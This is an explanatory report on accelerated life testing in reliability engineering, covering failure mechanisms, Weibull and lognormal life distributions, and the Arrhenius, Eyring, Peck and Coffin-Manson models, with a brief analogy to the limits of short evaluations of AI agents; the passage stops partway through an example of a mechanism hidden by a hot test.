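# Why accelerated life testing requires a known failure mechanism, and what AI evaluation lacks

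## What an accelerated life test measures and what it has to infer

Engineers use accelerated life testing to estimate how long a product will last without waiting for it to wear out in ordinary use. They run a sample of units under harsher conditions than the product will meet in service, such as higher temperature, humidity or voltage, and record when the units fail. From those failure times they calculate how long similar units would survive in ordinary use. Manufacturers have used these methods for decades, often on components and materials such as circuit boards, motor insulation and adhesives.

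*A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Eight months at ordinary temperature and voltage would cover only 4 to 7 percent of that service, and almost no good components would fail in that time. So the builders test under harsher conditions, such as in a hot chamber, and measure how long the components take to fail. They then have to infer how long the components will last in orbit, and that inference depends on a belief about what makes the components fail.

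### Failure, failure mode and failure mechanism

Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a failure as the "loss of ability to perform as required". *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, leaves the reliability engineer and the customer to decide what is required. It applies the same methods to a breakdown that kills someone and to a machine setting that has drifted slightly out of specification. In one study that Escobar and Meeker describe, engineers counted a light-emitting diode as failed once its light had dropped to 60 percent of its initial value.

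A failure mode is the way a failure shows itself, such as a valve that does not open or an engine that does not start, to use Electropedia's examples. A failure mechanism is the process that produces the failure. Different mechanisms can produce the same mode. An open circuit, which is a break in a path that should carry current, can occur because moisture has corroded the metal pad at the end of a wire. It can also result from fatigue, when repeated warming and cooling makes the board's materials expand by different amounts until a crack grows through a solder joint. A technician with a meter gets the same reading in both cases. GlobalSpec's *Failure Analysis of Engineering Materials* lists corrosion among the mechanisms behind open circuits, and IEEE's *Failure Analysis* names corrosion of bond pads and fatigue in solder joints as separate mechanisms.

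Humidity speeds up corrosion, while temperature swings drive fatigue cracks in the solder. A chamber that stays hot and damp for a month may corrode many pads but do little to the solder. If customers' boards will fail from fatigue, the tester will have collected plenty of open circuits but learned almost nothing about when those boards will fail.

The meanings of "failure mode" and "failure mechanism" vary between trades. ASM International (2026), a body for materials engineers, counts fatigue and corrosion among twelve primary failure *modes* and uses "mechanism" for how a failure progresses. The electronics usage suits accelerated testing better because it separates what a tester observes from what a stress speeds up.

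A failure mechanism does not have to be physical. The IEC's 2015 Electropedia entry for *failure mechanism* defines it as a "process that leads to failure" and notes that the process may be physical, chemical, logical or a mixture. The IEC has since marked the entry obsolete, but the point about logical processes holds for ordinary software. When a memory leak crashes a program, the crash is the failure mode and the mechanism is the leak, in which the program keeps taking memory without releasing it until the machine has none left.

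### Lifetimes and survivors

Units from the same production line fail at different times, so engineers describe a product's life with a life distribution, which gives the fraction of units that will have failed by any given time. In NIST's example of a car fuel pump, the fraction of pumps that have failed by hour *t* of running is 1 − exp[−(*t*/8000)^1.5]. This is a Weibull distribution, which is widely used in reliability engineering. A driver who runs the pump for 800 hours a year reaches 4,000 hours after five years, by which time about 30 percent of pumps will have failed.

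Reading the same curve in the other direction gives a quantile, the time by which a stated fraction of units has failed. The fuel pump's 30 percent quantile is about 4,000 hours, and its median is about 6,300. Its 10 percent quantile is about 1,800 hours, a little over two years of driving. A company that pays for repairs under warranty has more reason to care about the 10 percent figure than about the median. Someone who asks how long a part lasts usually wants a low quantile like this one.

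Engineers need failures to estimate a life distribution, but good products rarely fail. Most tests end on a fixed date with some units still running. Each survivor is a censored observation, meaning that engineers know its life exceeds the length of the test but not by how much. Statistical methods can use these observations, but the precision of an estimate, as NIST explains, depends on the number of failures rather than on the number of units or the length of the test. A test in which 5 of 10 units fail is therefore more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Memory chips have failure rates of a few parts per million per thousand hours. At a rate of ten per million, a laboratory that ran a thousand chips for a thousand hours would expect 0.01 failures. The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to get the data that would prove its reliability, which NIST calls the paradox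 of reliability analysis.

### Ways of bringing failures forward

An accelerated life test makes units fail sooner by raising one or more conditions, such as heat, humidity or mechanical load, above their ordinary level. Each raised condition is called a stress, or accelerating variable. A product's use conditions are the temperature, load, inputs and surroundings it meets in ordinary service.

The simplest method is to run the product more often. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years in a household that does 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor is life under use conditions divided by life under test conditions, here 14. The calculation assumes that the bearing survives the same number of loads at either pace, and the same assumption can fail for other products. A toaster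 that never cools down between slices builds up heat that it would not have in a kitchen. Certain parts of copying machines last for more cycles when the machine prints faster, so a faster test would overestimate how many cycles they last in normal use.

Running a product more often is meant to leave the conditions of each cycle unchanged, so ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference*, a software vendor's manual, treats the results as ordinary life data. IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023), the current standard, also lists "time and event compressed" tests separately from its other quantitative tests. This method can't shorten the test of a component that already works around the clock, as many in a satellite do, because there are no idle hours to remove.

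For such components, engineers can age the product faster. Higher temperature or humidity speeds up chemical processes, such as the weakening of a glued joint or the growth of a conducting filament across an insulator, which eventually causes a short circuit. Strong ultraviolet light similarly speeds up the breakdown of plastics and coatings.

Engineers can also increase the load on the product by raising the voltage or pressure or by widening the swings in temperature. A unit fails when its strength drops below the load on it. Because strength declines with age, a unit under a heavier load fails sooner. Some variables both speed up degradation and increase the load. Voltage, for example, can speed up an electrochemical reaction and also raise the load relative to the unit's strength. Escobar and Meeker warn that engineers may not know enough physics to model such cases adequately.

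NIST uses the term true acceleration only when high stress produces the same failures as ordinary use, but sooner. The IEC similarly says, in a note to Electropedia's entry for *accelerated test* (2015), that a test should not alter the basic failure modes, the mechanisms or their relative prevalence. Under true acceleration, the time to failure in use equals the time to failure in the test multiplied by an acceleration factor. According to NIST, a single factor is unlikely to apply to more than one mechanism, because each tends to respond differently to stress.

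Eight months of testing would represent the satellite's 10 to 15 years of life only at a high acceleration factor, between 15 and about 22. Escobar and Meeker cite a 1991 comment by the reliability engineer R. A. Evans, who thought factors of 10 "not unreasonable" and considered much larger ones mostly "figments of the imagination".

### Extrapolation in stress and extrapolation in time

Escobar and Meeker give example data from such a test, run on an electronic component they call Device-A. The component was meant to operate at 10 °C, and the engineers wanted to know whether it would meet its target failure rate through 10,000 hours and 30,000 hours (nearly three and a half years). They tested 165 units at four temperatures.

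| Temperature | Units on test | Units that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C (use conditions) | 30 | 0 |
| 40 °C | 100 | 10 |
| 60 °C | 20 | 9 |
| 80 °C | 15 | 14 |

All 33 failures happened at least 30 degrees above the temperature of interest, 10 °C. To estimate life at that temperature, the analysts fitted a line through the failure times at 40, 60 and 80 °C and extended it down to 10 °C. This is extrapolation in stress, and every accelerated test that raises a stress involves it.

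Many tests also require extrapolation in time because they end before the lifetime they are meant to estimate. At 40 °C, 90 of the 100 units were still working when observation ended, so the analyst has to predict their failure times from the fitted life distribution. Raising the stress replaces this extrapolation with one across stress levels. Hot units fail within the months available, so the analyst no longer has to predict later failures from a few early ones, but has to infer how long units last at lower temperatures.

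Several quite different curves can pass close to the same points at 40, 60 and 80 °C and then diverge at lower temperatures, so a line that fits those points well may still be wrong at 10 °C. Escobar and Meeker say that test data have very little power to detect any but the most serious faults in a model, and that there is typically no useful diagnostic information at stress levels close to use conditions, where the estimate is needed.

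A model that fits the test data better can make worse predictions. In one analysis they recount, the stresses were temperature and current density, and the analysts had added an interaction term, which lets the effect of one stress depend on the level of the other. The model then fit the data more closely at the high stress levels in the test. But when extrapolated to use conditions, it predicted *shorter* lives than the units had shown under test. The analysts could see this was wrong, because lower temperature and current should not wear the units out faster. If the model had instead been wrong by a factor of five in a believable direction, neither the fit nor the prediction would have given them a reason to suspect it.

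Extrapolation in time has a similar weakness. According to NIST, most products fail at a high rate in the first weeks or months, as manufacturing flaws show up, then at a roughly constant rate for most of their useful life, and finally at a rising rate as materials wear out. If a test covers only part of the level period, a constant failure rate will fit the data well, but an analyst who extends it to year 15 will miss the wear-out. Testing more units would not help, because watching a thousand components for eight months provides no data on how they behave in their tenth year.

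The justification therefore has to come from outside the test data. Escobar and Meeker think it should ideally come from detailed physical or chemical knowledge of how the stress affects the failure mechanism. Long experience with the same mechanism and stress can sometimes substitute for that knowledge. They concede that engineers often lack the knowledge and the time and money to get it. *Accelerated Life Tests* (Meeker and Escobar, 1999) describes a study of an integrated circuit in which the investigators believed that a first-order chemical reaction, whose speed is proportional to the amount of material left to react, would adequately describe the dominant failure mechanism. Chemists can check that claim by means other than counting failed circuits.

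### The same gap for AI agents

People who test AI systems have a similar problem. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and can use this ability to answer questions or write code. A language-model agent uses such a model to take a series of actions with tools, such as running commands, searching the web or sending messages, while keeping a record of earlier steps. That record has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once, or be shortened. An evaluation, in which developers or outside testers give the agent tasks and score what it does, may last some hours, but a company may then leave the agent running for weeks or months. A failure that requires a very long record or an unlucky run of inputs may never appear during the evaluation. Testers would therefore like to make such failures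 appear sooner by using harder tasks, more cluttered records or hostile inputs, and to calculate from the results how often the agent will fail in ordinary work. Like the satellite builders, they would need a reason from outside the test data to believe that the harsher conditions speed up the process that causes failures in service.

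## How the standard models turn stress into time

For a physical product, the reason from outside the test data is usually a rate law, a formula that links the level of stress to the speed of the failure mechanism. Engineers use a small set of these formulas, each for a particular kind of damage. *A Fundamental Overview of Accelerated Testing Analytical Models* pairs the Arrhenius model with chemical ageing at a steady temperature and the Coffin-Manson power law with mechanical fatigue, and lists a separate model for combined heat and humidity.

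The standard models all assume that extra stress shortens every unit's life by the same factor. A unit that would last *t* hours in use lasts *t*/*AF* hours in the test, where *AF* is the acceleration factor. At a factor of 10, the car fuel pumps described earlier would reach 10 percent failures after about 180 hours instead of 1,800, and their median life would drop from 6,300 hours to 630. The life distribution keeps its shape and only the time scale changes, so an engineer needs only *AF* to convert test results to ordinary use. The models differ in what the engineer has to know to compute *AF*.

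### Use rate and reciprocity

For a product that runs in cycles, the factor can be a plain ratio of speeds:

*AF* = cycles per week in the test ÷ cycles per week in use

For the washing machine bearing this is 112/8 = 14. The damage there is wear, and the engineer only has to count loads.

The count relies on the number of cycles to failure being the same at any pace, an assumption reliability engineers call reciprocity. Reciprocity held in an experiment on electrical insulation that Escobar and Meeker cite. Raising the frequency of the alternating voltage from 60 to 412 cycles per second shortened the insulation's life by a factor of roughly 6.9, the ratio of the two frequencies.

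Reciprocity requires each unit to return to its normal resting state before the next cycle begins, so it fails for the toaster that never cools down. The same limit applies to metal fatigue tests. At 50 cycles per second, a million cycles take about five hours and a hundred million take about 20 days, so laboratories have a strong incentive to go faster, but a specimen that flexes too quickly heats up. Engineers have also worried that changing the speed of a rolling bearing would change how the lubricant spreads over the surface.

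When reciprocity fails, engineers often replace the ratio with a power of it:

*AF* = (test rate ÷ use rate)^*p*

Reciprocity is the case *p* = 1. The copying machine parts that last for more cycles at high printing speeds have a *p* below 1. If *p* were 0.8, running such a part 14 times as often would shorten its life by a factor of about 8, and an engineer who assumed 14 would overstate its life in the office by about three quarters. Tests at two or more speeds give an estimate of *p*, but they don't account for damage that happens while the product stands idle. For example, testing a bearing on 12 years' worth of laundry in 10 months leaves out more than 11 years of standing in a damp room.

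The same idea applies to light. Some outdoor test sites use mirrors to concentrate sunlight fivefold on paints and plastics. If damage depends only on the total dose of ultraviolet light, the acceleration factor is 5. Escobar and Meeker note reports of materials for which it isn't, and the usual correction is again to add an exponent, which makes the factor 5^*p*.

### Arrhenius: heat and chemical reactions

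In the late 1800s the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found, by observation, a formula that describes how the rate *R* of a simple chemical reaction depends on temperature:

*R* = *C* × exp(−*E*/*kT*)

*T* is the absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15), and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *C* and *E* are constants of the material. *E* is the activation energy, which in a one-step reaction is the least energy that molecules need to react. The reaction speeds up in a warmer material because a larger share of the molecules have that much energy. The higher *E* is, the more a given rise in temperature speeds up the reaction.

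To get from a reaction rate to a lifetime, suppose that a first-order reaction weakens a glued joint. After time *t* the joint has lost a strength of *D* × [1 − exp(−*Rt*)], where *D* is the most it can ever lose. The joint fails when the loss reaches some threshold *d*. Solving for the time of failure gives

*t* = −ln(1 − *d*/*D*) ÷ *R*

The rate appears only as a divisor. A reaction that runs twice as fast halves the life of the joint, wherever the engineer sets the threshold. The acceleration factor is therefore the rate at the test temperature *T*₁ divided by the rate at the use temperature *T*₀. The constant *C* cancels, which leaves

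*AF* = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*₁)]

The engineer chooses the two temperatures, so the activation energy is the only unknown in the acceleration factor. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* warns that if an analyst assumes this value instead of estimating it, that assumption alone determines the factor.

Escobar and Meeker apply the formula to a proposed 120 °C test of an electrical power element with an adhesive bond, meant for use at 50 °C. The two absolute temperatures are 393.15 and 323.15 kelvins, and (1/*k*) × (1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*₁) comes to 6.39 per electronvolt. An activation energy of 0.5 eV gives an acceleration factor of exp(3.2), or 24.5. But experience with the product suggested a value between 0.4 and 0.6 eV, and those limits give factors of 12.9 and 46.4. A thousand hours of testing would represent from a year and a half to more than five years of service.

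Extrapolating further widens the range of estimated lifetimes. *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT)*, a set of university course notes by Maghsoodloo, gives the example of ten bonds between two different metals, which weaken as atoms diffuse across the joint and leave voids behind. At 100 °C the bonds lasted 190 hours on average. With an activation energy of 0.90 eV, the acceleration factor between 100 °C and 25 °C is 1,142, so the estimated life at 25 °C is about 25 years. The notes give 0.9 to 1.1 eV as the usual range for this kind of diffusion. At 1.1 eV the factor would be about 5,460 and the estimate 118 years, with the same failure times and mechanism.

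An engineer can also estimate the activation energy from the test. Taking logarithms of the life formula gives

ln(life) = constant + *E* × (1/*kT*)

This relationship is a straight line when log life is plotted against 1/*kT*, and its slope is the activation energy. Escobar and Meeker fit such a line to the Device-A data. They assume that lifetimes at each temperature follow a lognormal distribution, so the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve, and that this curve is equally wide at every temperature. The median and all other quantiles then fall on parallel lines.

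On the Arrhenius axis, 80 °C lies at 32.9, 40 °C at 37.1 and 10 °C at 41.0. The temperatures that produced failures span 4.2 units, and the line must be extrapolated another 3.9 units to reach 10 °C, the temperature of interest. Life at 10 °C would be about 7 times life at 40 °C if the slope were 0.5 eV, and nearly 16 times if it were 0.7 eV.

Maghsoodloo estimates the life of motor insulation meant for use at 180 °C. The experimenters ran ten units to failure at each of 190, 220, 240 and 260 °C, and average life fell from 8,782 hours to 2,638, 1,581 and 1,116. The fitted slope is 0.65 eV, which gives an estimated life of about 11,460 hours at 180 °C. Lifetimes at 260 °C vary by 39 percent around the average, compared with 14 to 17 percent in the other groups, possibly because a different mechanism had set in. Without the 260 °C units, the slope rises to about 0.71 eV and the estimate to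 about 12,500 hours. The correction is small because 180 °C is so close to the lowest test temperature. A similar change in slope would matter much more in Device-A's extrapolation.

The Arrhenius model is well supported for motor insulation. The statistician Wayne Nelson, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, wrote that when such data do not fit the Arrhenius line, "the data are suspect rather than the relationship". The model is less well supported elsewhere, because most degradation involves several steps, each with its own activation energy. The formula describes the whole process only if one slow step controls the pace or if the combined steps happen to behave like a single reaction over the relevant temperatures. Escobar and Meeker call that a strong assumption, usually impossible to verify completely, and prefer the term "quasi-activation energy". The formula also fails when two reactions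 with different activation energies run side by side, or when the material itself changes. Maghsoodloo warns that almost all metals change their properties above half their melting temperature, and advises testers to stay below that point. For a few products, heat isn't a stress at all. ReliaSoft mentions plasma-filled bulbs, which last longer when they are warm, so the fitted constant is negative.

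### Eyring: an extra temperature term and a second stress

Arrhenius had only his observations to go on. The chemist Henry Eyring later supplied a physical theory of reaction rates, and it puts a further temperature term in front of the exponential:

*R* = *C* × *T*^*m* × exp(−*E*/*kT*)

The value of *m* depends on the reaction. Published applications have used values from 0, which gives the Arrhenius formula, to 1. The acceleration factor becomes (*T*₁/*T*₀)^*m* times the Arrhenius factor.

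In Escobar and Meeker's example, an electronic device fails in its metallization, the thin metal layer that carries current between the device's parts. The device normally runs at 90 °C, the test runs at 160 °C, and the activation energy is about 1.2 eV. These values give an Arrhenius factor of 491. With *m* = 1, the new term multiplies that factor by 433/363, or 1.19, for a total of 586.

The 19 percent difference is misleading because it assumes the same activation energy in both formulas. An engineer who estimates that energy from failures will get a lower value under Eyring's formula, since the term in front already accounts for part of the effect of heat. Around any temperature *T*, Eyring's formula is as steep as an Arrhenius formula with activation energy *E* + *mkT*. At 160 °C, *kT* is 0.037 eV. If an engineer estimated 1.2 eV under Arrhenius from tests near that temperature, the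 estimate under Eyring with *m* = 1 would be about 1.16 eV, and the factor down to 90 °C would be about 483. That is slightly lower than the Arrhenius factor, not 19 percent higher. Escobar and Meeker found the same tendency in their own calculations, and add that only extremely large amounts of data could separate *m* from *E*. Engineers often leave the extra term out.

Eyring's formula is more useful as a frame for a second stress. The generalised version multiplies the rate by another exponential:

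*R* = *C* × *T*^*m* × exp(−*E*/*kT*) × exp(*aX* + *bX*/*kT*)

*X* is the second stress, often expressed as a logarithm, and *a* and *b* are further constants of the mechanism, where *b* measures the interaction between the second stress and temperature. If *b* is zero, the acceleration factor is the product of one factor for temperature and one for the second stress. An engineer can then reach a large total factor without pushing either stress to an extreme.

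If *X* is the logarithm of the stress, the second part becomes a power of the stress. When the stress is electric current per unit area, the result is Black's equation. It describes electromigration, in which a heavy current pushes metal atoms along a conductor until a gap opens or metal squeezes out at the side.

Engineers use the same kind of power law for voltage on its own:

*AF* = (test voltage ÷ use voltage)^*n*

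The inverse power law follows from a simple model of ageing insulation, in which the voltage the insulation can withstand declines in proportion to *t*^(−1/*n*), and the insulation breaks down when this strength falls to the voltage across it. With *n* = 9, strength drops by only 23 percent over a tenfold increase in age, so a modest rise in voltage causes breakdown much earlier. Engineers who tested insulation for generator bars, meant for 120 volts per millimetre, estimated an exponent of 9, which implies that the insulation lasts about 23 times as long at 120 as at 170. An exponent of 7 would make that factor 11, and an exponent of 11 would make it 46. None of the 15 specimens tested at 170, the lowest test level, failed within 6,480 hours, so every failure behind the estimate happened at 190 or above. Escobar and Meeker point out that the model of declining strength is not based on any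 knowledge of what happens to the insulation's molecules.

### Peck: heat and humidity

Plastic-cased chips introduced a corrosion problem. Water vapour passes through the epoxy casing, or along the metal leads, and makes the surface between neighbouring aluminium lines conductive. When there is a voltage between the lines, current leaks across and corrodes the metal. For many years manufacturers checked for this by running chips for 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 percent relative humidity, without knowing how the results related to a chip's life in other conditions. The 2017 paper *Characterizing the Natural Temperature and Humidity Environment Severity* observes that this combination of temperature and humidity never occurs naturally.

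In 1986 Peck, in *Comprehensive Model for Humidity Testing Correlation*, set out to find the relation. Individual laboratories had each fitted formulas to a handful of tests, and Peck thought that a formula could fit a few points perfectly and still be wrong. He collected the published median lives for this kind of corrosion, 61 data points in all, and divided each by the life of the same product at 85 °C and 85 percent, so that differences between products would largely cancel. He then looked for the constants that best reproduced the ratios in

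life = *A* × *RH*^(−*n*) × exp(*E*/*kT*)

where *RH* is relative humidity. This is the generalised Eyring formula with the logarithm of humidity as the second stress, no interaction and no extra temperature term. His best values were *n* = 2.66 and *E* = 0.79 eV.

The acceleration factor has one part for each stress:

*AF* = (*RH*₁/*RH*₀)^*n* × exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*₁)]

For a product that will spend its life at 40 °C and 60 percent humidity, the standard test gives a humidity factor of (85/60)^2.66, or 2.5, and a temperature factor of 39.6, for an overall factor of 100. Maghsoodloo rounds the exponent to 2.7 and gets 101. Peck regarded two other pairs of constants as nearly equivalent: an exponent of 2.50 with an activation energy of 0.81 eV, and 3.00 with 0.77 eV. These give overall factors of 104 and 103. A higher exponent compensates for a lower activation energy, so the data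 determine the overall factor more precisely than they determine either constant.

Those precise constants did not hold for newer chips. Hallberg and Peck (1991), in *Recent Humidity Accelerations, a Base for Testing Standards*, repeated the exercise with 87 data points published from 1979 on, dropping the earlier tests, many of which had used home-made equipment. The best constants were 3.0 and 0.9 eV, which give a factor of 188 for the same product at 40 °C and 60 percent humidity. Maghsoodloo describes a test in which microelectronic circuits lasted an average of 800 hours at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity. With the 1986 constants, and the exponent rounded, 800 hours in that test corresponds to a little over 9 years at 40 °C and 60 percent humidity, compared with 17 years using the later constants.

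The mechanism was still aluminium corrosion, but the epoxy had changed. Manufacturers had been reducing its chlorine content since about 1979. In one study that Hallberg and Peck cite, the share of test circuits that failed within 2,500 hours fell steadily to almost nothing as chlorine dropped from 70 parts per million to zero. Activation energies for longer-lived products averaged about 0.9 eV. Some of the older, shorter-lived samples may also have let water in along the leads instead of through the plastic. An engineer in 1991 who identified the mechanism correctly but used constants from older epoxy would have been wrong by nearly a factor of two.

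Peck described the limits of his formula. Epoxy has a glass transition temperature, above which it softens and lets water through much faster. In a test at 150 °C, devices whose epoxy had a stated transition temperature of 145 °C failed almost ten times sooner than the formula predicts. Peck also had no data on epoxy packages below 50 percent humidity, and he expected that below about 30 percent they might outlast his predictions. He advised engineers to evaluate significantly different casing materials separately.

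Low humidity matters because the rival formulas diverge there. Hallberg and Peck list several, each fitted by its originators to limited data. At a fixed temperature and 60 percent humidity, three of them predict lives 3, 4 and 5 times as long as at 85 percent. At 20 percent, the same three predict lives 77 times, more than 100,000 times and 20 times as long. A laboratory's choice of formula would therefore make little difference to the predicted life of a product in a damp climate, but a very large difference for one in a desert. The 1991 data extended down to 20 percent humidity only for bare chips, whose median life at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity was 15 hours, because chips in their casings would have taken far too long to fail.

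Researchers have since applied Peck's formula to much more than aluminium corrosion. *Accelerated Testing and Modeling of Potential-Induced Degradation as a Function of Temperature* uses its form for solar modules that lose power because of the high voltage between their cells and their surroundings. The researchers derived that model from the modules' own power losses. The 2017 paper on natural environments instead uses customary constants for aluminium corrosion to compare standard tests of whole products and circuit assemblies with climate records. That is reasonable for products that will fail through aluminium corrosion. In *Temperature and Humidity Accelerated Life Testing*, Schenkelberg cautions that the relation concerns moisture failures of chips in epoxy and is not a general model of heat and humidity. He recommends fitting the constants to the product being tested.

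### Coffin-Manson: swings in temperature

Steady heat does little to a part that fails from fatigue, as solder joints do, because it keeps warming up and cooling down. For such parts the Coffin-Manson relation gives the number of cycles *N* that a part survives when each cycle swings through a temperature range Δ*T*:

*N* = *A* ÷ (Δ*T*)^*b*

*A* and *b* are constants of the material and the test set-up. Engineers first used the relation as an empirical description of failures in the hot section of jet engines. It has the same form as the power law for voltage, and the constant *A* cancels in the same way:

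*AF* = (Δ*T*₁/Δ*T*₀)^*b*

Suppose that a product's temperature swings by 40 °C in use and 100 °C in the test, a ratio of 2.5. Nelson suggests an exponent of about 2 for some metals, which gives a factor of 6.25, and about 5 for the plastic that encloses integrated circuits, which gives a factor of 98. The factor converts test cycles into service cycles, so the engineer still needs to know how often the product warms and cools in use. At one cycle a day, 1,000 test cycles represent 17 years of service for the metal. For the plastic they would represent 267 years, which is not credible, although nothing in the test data contradicts it.

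Maghsoodloo's notes on power laws give ranges of exponents: 2 to 3 for metals and electronic solder joints, 4 to 7 for fatigue in intermetallic compounds, and 4 to 10 for microelectronic parts. With a ratio of 2.5, the last range gives acceleration factors from 39 to about 9,500. "Microelectronic" is clearly too broad a description of what breaks, and even "solder joint" may be too broad. Huang (2023), in a dissertation on lead-free solder, found that researchers had developed most fatigue models for particular solders, components and circuit boards, and that no one had compared the models across these conditions. An engineer with a new board may therefore not know whether any published model applies to it.

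Further limits come from the cycle itself. Below some threshold a swing may do little or no damage, in which case the product will outlast the prediction. The highest temperature in the cycle can also matter, especially above two or three tenths of a metal's melting point, and so can the speed of cycling, for example if heat builds up. An extended version of the relation multiplies *N* by two more terms:

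*N* = *A* × (Δ*T*)^(−*b*) × *f*^(−*c*) × exp(*E*/*kT*ₘₐₓ)

Here *f* is the number of cycles per unit of time and *T*ₘₐₓ is the highest temperature in the cycle. The power of *f* corrects for a failure of reciprocity, as *p* did for the copying machines, and the exponential comes from the Arrhenius equation. The engineer now has to find three constants instead of the one in the simple relation.

### One oven and several acceleration factors

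In each of these formulas, the engineer sets the stress levels, and the unknown constants depend on the process that causes the product to fail. *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), published by JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, therefore lists activation energies and acceleration factors by failure mechanism and restricts its models to named materials. A reader has to know which mechanism made a chip fail to look up the right values.

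Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of devices in an oven at 85 °C to estimate how long they would last at 40 °C, but has not identified the failure mechanism. The table shows the effect of not knowing it, using the Arrhenius formula with activation energies from Maghsoodloo, Peck, and Escobar and Meeker.

| What ends the device's life | Activation energy | Factor, 85 °C against 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
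| Semiconductor failures, usual range | 0.3 to 0.6 eV | 4 to 16 |
| Aluminium corrosion (humidity unchanged) | 0.79 eV | 40 |
| Defects in silicon junctions | 0.8 eV | 41 |
| Diffusion between two metals | 0.9 to 1.1 eV | 66 to 168 |
| Metallization failure in Escobar and Meeker's example | 1.2 eV | 267 |

A thousand hours in that oven represent less than six months of service with the factor at the top of the table and about 30 years with the one at the bottom. The oven, the test duration and the number of failed devices could be identical in both cases. The technician from the earlier example, whose meter shows an open circuit, can't tell from the reading which factor to use. If the cause is solder fatigue, none of the factors applies, because a joint in a steady oven heats up and cools down only once, however long the test runs.

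## The condition that stress must speed up the same mechanism

When an engineer multiplies hours in an oven by an acceleration factor, the multiplication is the last step of an argument that needs five premises, or conditions:

1. *Relevance.* The failures in the test are ones that occur in use.
2. *Completeness.* The test has not missed any mechanism that ends life in use.
3. *Justified rate law.* Something besides the test data supports the form of the formula that links stress to speed.
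4. *Pure rescaling.* Stress changes the speed of the process and leaves the shape of the life distribution alone.
5. *Same population.* The tested units represent the units that the manufacturer ships.

This report made the division into five by combining guidance from separate sources. Escobar and Meeker advise that a test must produce the failure mode that occurs in the field, and that engineers should raise the variables that cause actual failures. They also warn that different mechanisms may speed up at different rates. Pure rescaling is part of what NIST means by true acceleration. In *An Accelerated Life Test Model Based on Reliability Kinetics*, Meeker and LuValle (1995) ask for models based on the physics and chemistry of the failure mechanism.

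### Why a single reaction only rescales time

Pure rescaling can follow from simple chemistry. The life of the glued joint in the Arrhenius model depends on the reaction rate *R* and on the share of the removable strength that the joint can lose before it fails. That share differs between joints, perhaps because one has more glue than another. If joint *i* fails after losing a share *s*ᵢ, its life is

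*t*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ ÷ *R*, where *c*ᵢ = −ln(1 − *s*ᵢ)

The number *c*ᵢ belongs to the joint and stays the same in the oven. The rate *R* depends on temperature and is the same for every joint. An oven that makes the reaction run *AF* times as fast therefore divides every life by *AF*, for weak and strong joints alike, and so

fraction failed by time *t* in the test = fraction failed by time *AF* × *t* in use

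Escobar and Meeker call this the scale-accelerated failure-time model. In the car fuel pump's formula, 1 − exp[−(*t*/8000)^1.5], a factor of 10 changes the 8,000 to 800 but doesn't change the exponent of 1.5, which engineers call the shape parameter. In a lognormal distribution, the corresponding parameter is the spread of the logarithms of the lifetimes, which also stays the same.

The derivation assumes that heat changes only *R*. If the oven also softened the glue, so that joints failed after a smaller loss of strength, each *c*ᵢ would change, probably by a different proportion.

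Stress can also change the shape of the lifetime distribution. A document from NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, describes a relation in which life in use is *AF* × (life in the test)^*n*. The Weibull shape parameter in use is then the one from the test divided by *n*, so the two are equal only if *n* is 1. Suppose the shape parameter is 3 in the test and *n* is 1.5, so it is 2 in use. An engineer who estimated the median life correctly but kept the shape parameter at 3 would expect 1 percent of units to have failed by 24 percent of the median life. In fact, 1 percent would have failed by 12 percent of the median life, and the first warranty claims would arrive in about half the expected time.

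### Two reactions with different activation energies

Escobar and Meeker show that a second reaction is enough to destroy pure rescaling. If two reactions weaken the joint at the same time, the strength it has lost by time *t* is

*D*₁ × [1 − exp(−*R*₁*t*)] + *D*₂ × [1 − exp(−*R*₂*t*)]

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the most that each reaction can remove. In the oven *R*₁ becomes *AF*₁ × *R*₁ and *R*₂ becomes *AF*₂ × *R*₂. If the two factors are equal, time appears in the formula only as *AF* × *t*, and the earlier result still holds. Reactions with different activation energies have different factors, and then no single number converts time in the oven into time in use.

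Suppose each reaction can remove 40 percent of the joint's original strength, and that in use the slow reaction runs at a rate of 0.01 per year and the fast one at 0.1 per year. The oven speeds up the slow reaction by a factor of 100 and the fast one by a factor of 10, so both run at 1 per year there.

| Loss of strength at which the joint fails | Life in the test | Life in use | Acceleration factor |
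|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.29 years | 5.9 years | 20 |
| 40 percent | 0.69 years | 18 years | 26 |
| 60 percent | 1.39 years | 70 years | 50 |

A joint that fails after losing 60 percent of its strength lasts about 5 times as long in the oven as one that fails after losing 20 percent, but 12 times as long in use. The life distribution therefore has a different shape in use than in the oven, and an engineer who applied the middle acceleration factor of 26 to all the joints would overestimate the life of the weakest by more than a quarter.

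The factor varies because equal losses of strength come from different mixtures of damage. When a joint in the oven has lost 40 percent of its strength, each reaction has caused half the loss. At the same loss in use, the fast reaction has caused 33 percentage points and the slow one fewer than 7. Measuring strength in this oven would not reveal the problem, because two reactions that run at the same rate together produce the same curve as a single first-order reaction.

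Escobar and Meeker address this by modeling each important step separately. If engineers can observe the individual processes, for example by measuring the product of each reaction, they may be able to estimate how temperature affects each rate. They would then use the two rates to calculate the total damage at the use temperature, without an overall factor.

### A mechanism that the test hides

Mechanisms can also act independently, and the first to finish destroys the unit. A hot test can then give a precise but badly wrong prediction. In a hypothetical example, a device will run at 55 °C, and its manufacturer tests it at 125 °C. Two mechanisms can destroy it, and the Arrhenius formula describes both correctly.

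| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation energy | 1.0 eV | 0.3 eV |
| Time to failure at 125 °C | 1,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
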